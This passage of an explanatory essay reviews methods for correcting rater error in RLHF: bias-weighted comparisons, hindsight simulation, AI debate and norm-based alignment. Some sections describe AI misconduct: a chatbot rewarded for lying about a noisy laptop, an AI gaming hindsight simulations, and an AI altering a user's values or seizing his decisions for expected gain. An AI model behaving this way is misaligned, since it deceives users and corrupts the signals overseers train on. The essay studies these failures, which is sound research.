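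In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on the damage from such mistakes that depends on how far the rater's beliefs are from an ideal set. They also simulated raters judging a program that moves around a small grid. Raters whose beliefs matched the program's real abilities produced the best results in three of four comparisons. In a study with people, the researchers encouraged one group to think an AI was capable and another to think it wasn't. This had a small effect on their preferences, but neither group differed significantly from people who had received no encouragement. Telling raters what an AI can do is easy and probably worthwhile, but this study gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

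### Counting suspect comparisons for less

Some errors come from faulty reasoning about facts the rater knows. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most then said she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

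Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give such answers less influence on the reward model. They assume that people have true preferences that a bias can hide, and that an AI judge can tell when this has probably happened. The judge reads the question and the two answers and estimates D, the probability that a bias explains the rater's choice. Each comparison then gets its own value of β:

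β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k is how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a comparison with a D of 0.2 has a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.8 has a β of 0.05. During training, β multiplies the amount by which a comparison changes the scores. When two answers start with equal scores, the comparison with the lower D has about 20 times as much influence, so one good choice can outweigh three biased ones.

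Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They paired a reasonable answer to each question with a biased one and, instead of using real raters, labelled the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of comparisons. Before training on these comparisons, the chatbot gave the reasonable answer 42.4% of the time.

| Labels favouring the biased answer | Reasonable answers after ordinary training | Reasonable answers with β adjusted |
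|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The chatbot copied the majority's mistake almost every time with ordinary training. With the adjustment, it did better than it had originally, even when five labels in six were wrong. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed. In a smaller test of 21 questions, the adjusted method again did far better than ordinary training, but its lead over the untrained chatbot could have been due to chance.

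The improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the chatbot's rate of reasonable answers was over 80 percentage points higher than after ordinary training. For the four kinds where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the chatbot did no worse than after ordinary training, but it gained at most one point.

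The method also ignores suspect comparisons rather than reversing them, so if every rater made the same mistake about a topic, it would have no good comparisons to learn from on that topic.

Researchers also had to tell the system what a bias was. They used 20 labelled examples of each kind to correct the judge where it tended to get the answer backwards, and chose the values of θ and k that best separated reasonable answers from biased ones. Probability theory supplies the right answer in Linda's case, but Leo's question about leaving university has no such answer, so treating his preference for risk as a bias would impose the judge's preference on him. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where psychologists have long shown that people reason badly. This is a good defence for errors of logic, but a weaker one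 for a question like Leo's, where, as Infante and his co-authors argued, there may be no inner rational agent whose choices the judge could recover.

### Asking after the consequences

A developer could use the consequences of advice to reveal errors in how people evaluate it, instead of asking a judge to find them. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a method called hindsight simulation. A rater reads a chatbot's advice, sees a simulation of what happens when someone follows it, and then rates the advice. The method assumes that people judge advice better by its results than by what it promises.

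Suppose a student needs a quiet laptop. One chatbot admits that the only model she can afford is noisy, and she rates its answer 4 out of 10. Another says that the same model is silent, and she gives it 8. Training on these ratings rewards the lie. Raising her expectations would no longer raise the chatbot's score if she instead rated the answers after seeing a simulated week in which the fan is loud throughout her lectures. She might then give the lie 1 and the honest answer 6, since the honest answer would have led her to save up for a better laptop.

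Liang and colleagues argue that the method still helps when the simulated outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world instead of an independent source. In their experiments with shopping, restaurant and course advice, chatbots trained this way served users better than those trained on immediate ratings. An AI could defeat the method if it learned to make the simulated outcomes look better than the real ones would be. It could also mislead users unintentionally if it didn't know that the laptop was noisy.

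Luck is a smaller problem. Good advice will look bad in a single simulation if things happen to go wrong, but the developer can run the simulation many times and average the ratings.

Evaluations made in hindsight can also be wrong. An AI that learned from the students in the cold-water experiment would add 30 seconds of discomfort to every unpleasant procedure, and the cult recruit would rate his cult highly. Simulating hindsight probably brings evaluations much closer to what a person wants in cases like the noisy laptop, where the buyer's standards stay the same and only her information changes. When the experience changes her standards or distorts her memory, her later evaluation becomes the unreliable one.

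### Giving the rater help

Many of the errors described in the previous section arose because people had too little time to check. An AI assistant could look for flaws and point them out.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each gets a reward for winning. The method assumes that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. For example, one AI might claim that a 1,024-line program is correct, while the other AI claims that it contains a faulty line. The other AI then has to say which half contains the fault, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten steps, only one line remains for the judge to read, so neither AI can win by relying on the program's length. If that line is sound, the AI that claimed there was a fault loses.

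Experiments have given debate moderate support. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AIs debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Both human and AI judges answered more accurately after a debate than without help. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate also helped there when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but results on other tasks were mixed. Researchers at OpenAI tried using a single AI critic to review computer code. It found more faults than paid reviewers did but also reported faults that didn't exist.

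Those tasks have correct answers. Debate is less promising when the dispute doesn't come down to something a judge can check, as when a program fails because of how a hundred individually correct lines interact. Debate can reduce errors that come from missing facts, but it leaves the judge's values and habits in place. If she trusts a confident tone, both debaters will learn to sound confident. As Biechy and colleagues point out, debate still relies on people's choices to reveal what they truly prefer. If two AIs argued about whether Leo should study the piano, they could correct his ideas about what pianists earn, but he would still have to decide how much money matters.

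### Norms and reasons in place of preferences

Another response is to stop treating preferences as the target of AI alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor summary of what people value, partly because people often build them from reasons and values as they go. They propose that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects.

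Human professionals already work somewhat like this. A patient with a cold may prefer antibiotics, but a good doctor can refuse to prescribe them without first uncovering his deepest wishes. An advice chatbot could follow the norm that an adviser must mention important facts the other person has overlooked. That norm would be enough for it to choose the frank answer to Leo over the flattering one, without a theory of what Leo really wants. The proposal assumes that people can agree on norms more easily than anyone can infer their preferences. This is plausible for honesty, but less so for whether a chatbot should help a teenager hide something from her parents.

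Someone also has to find out what people would agree to. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) designed a process in which a chatbot interviews people about a difficult question, such as how an AI should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what they would pay attention to in order to choose well, and summarizes each answer as a short description of a value. Participants then compare pairs of values and say whether someone who moved from one to the other would become wiser. These judgments form a network called a moral graph, and the AI follows the values that participants judge wisest for the situation.

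The researchers tried this with a sample of Americans, and most felt that the process represented them well. People who disagree about abortion may still agree that a frightened girl needs help to think clearly, so asking for reasons can reveal common ground that a vote would not show. But feeling well represented is itself an evaluation and may also be faulty. In the choice blindness experiments, people readily explained choices they had never made, so participants might also accept a well-worded value that the interviewer had partly invented.

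The comparisons may not produce a clear winner either. Suppose a third of participants rank honesty first, kindness second and loyalty third, another third rank kindness first, loyalty second and honesty third, and the rest rank loyalty first, honesty second and kindness third. Two thirds then think honesty wiser than kindness, two thirds think kindness wiser than loyalty, and two thirds think loyalty wiser than honesty. Someone has to choose a rule for breaking this cycle, because the participants' judgements don't provide one.

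Norms therefore reduce the gap when people's considered standards are clearer than their reactions to particular answers. Otherwise, they move the gap from the rater's judgments to those of the group that writes the standards. Even then, other people can examine and dispute a written norm more easily than a rater's instincts, which are hidden in thousands of comparisons.

### When it is easier to change the person

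An AI that tries to satisfy someone's values can also succeed by altering them. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this in an appendix. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that Leo's present goals are what count, and gives a 5% chance to the idea that whatever he ends up wanting is what counts. If it leaves him alone, he will achieve 50 points by either standard. It could instead persuade him to love something it can supply without effort. He would then achieve 100 points by his new standards and, because the change hardly interferes with his old plans, 48 by his present ones. The AI expects

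0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 48 = 50.6

This is more than 50, so it changes him, even though it thinks he would almost certainly be worse off.

Leo's mistakes would add to the AI's incentive to take control. If he achieved only 40 of a possible 50 points because he kept reaching for his phone, an AI that was certain of his goals could still gain 10 by taking over his decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics doesn't represent self-determination, so it can't distinguish helping Leo to practise from controlling him. A developer who wanted the AI to respect that difference would have to add it as a further normative assumption, and Leo might reasonably want a say in how she defined it.
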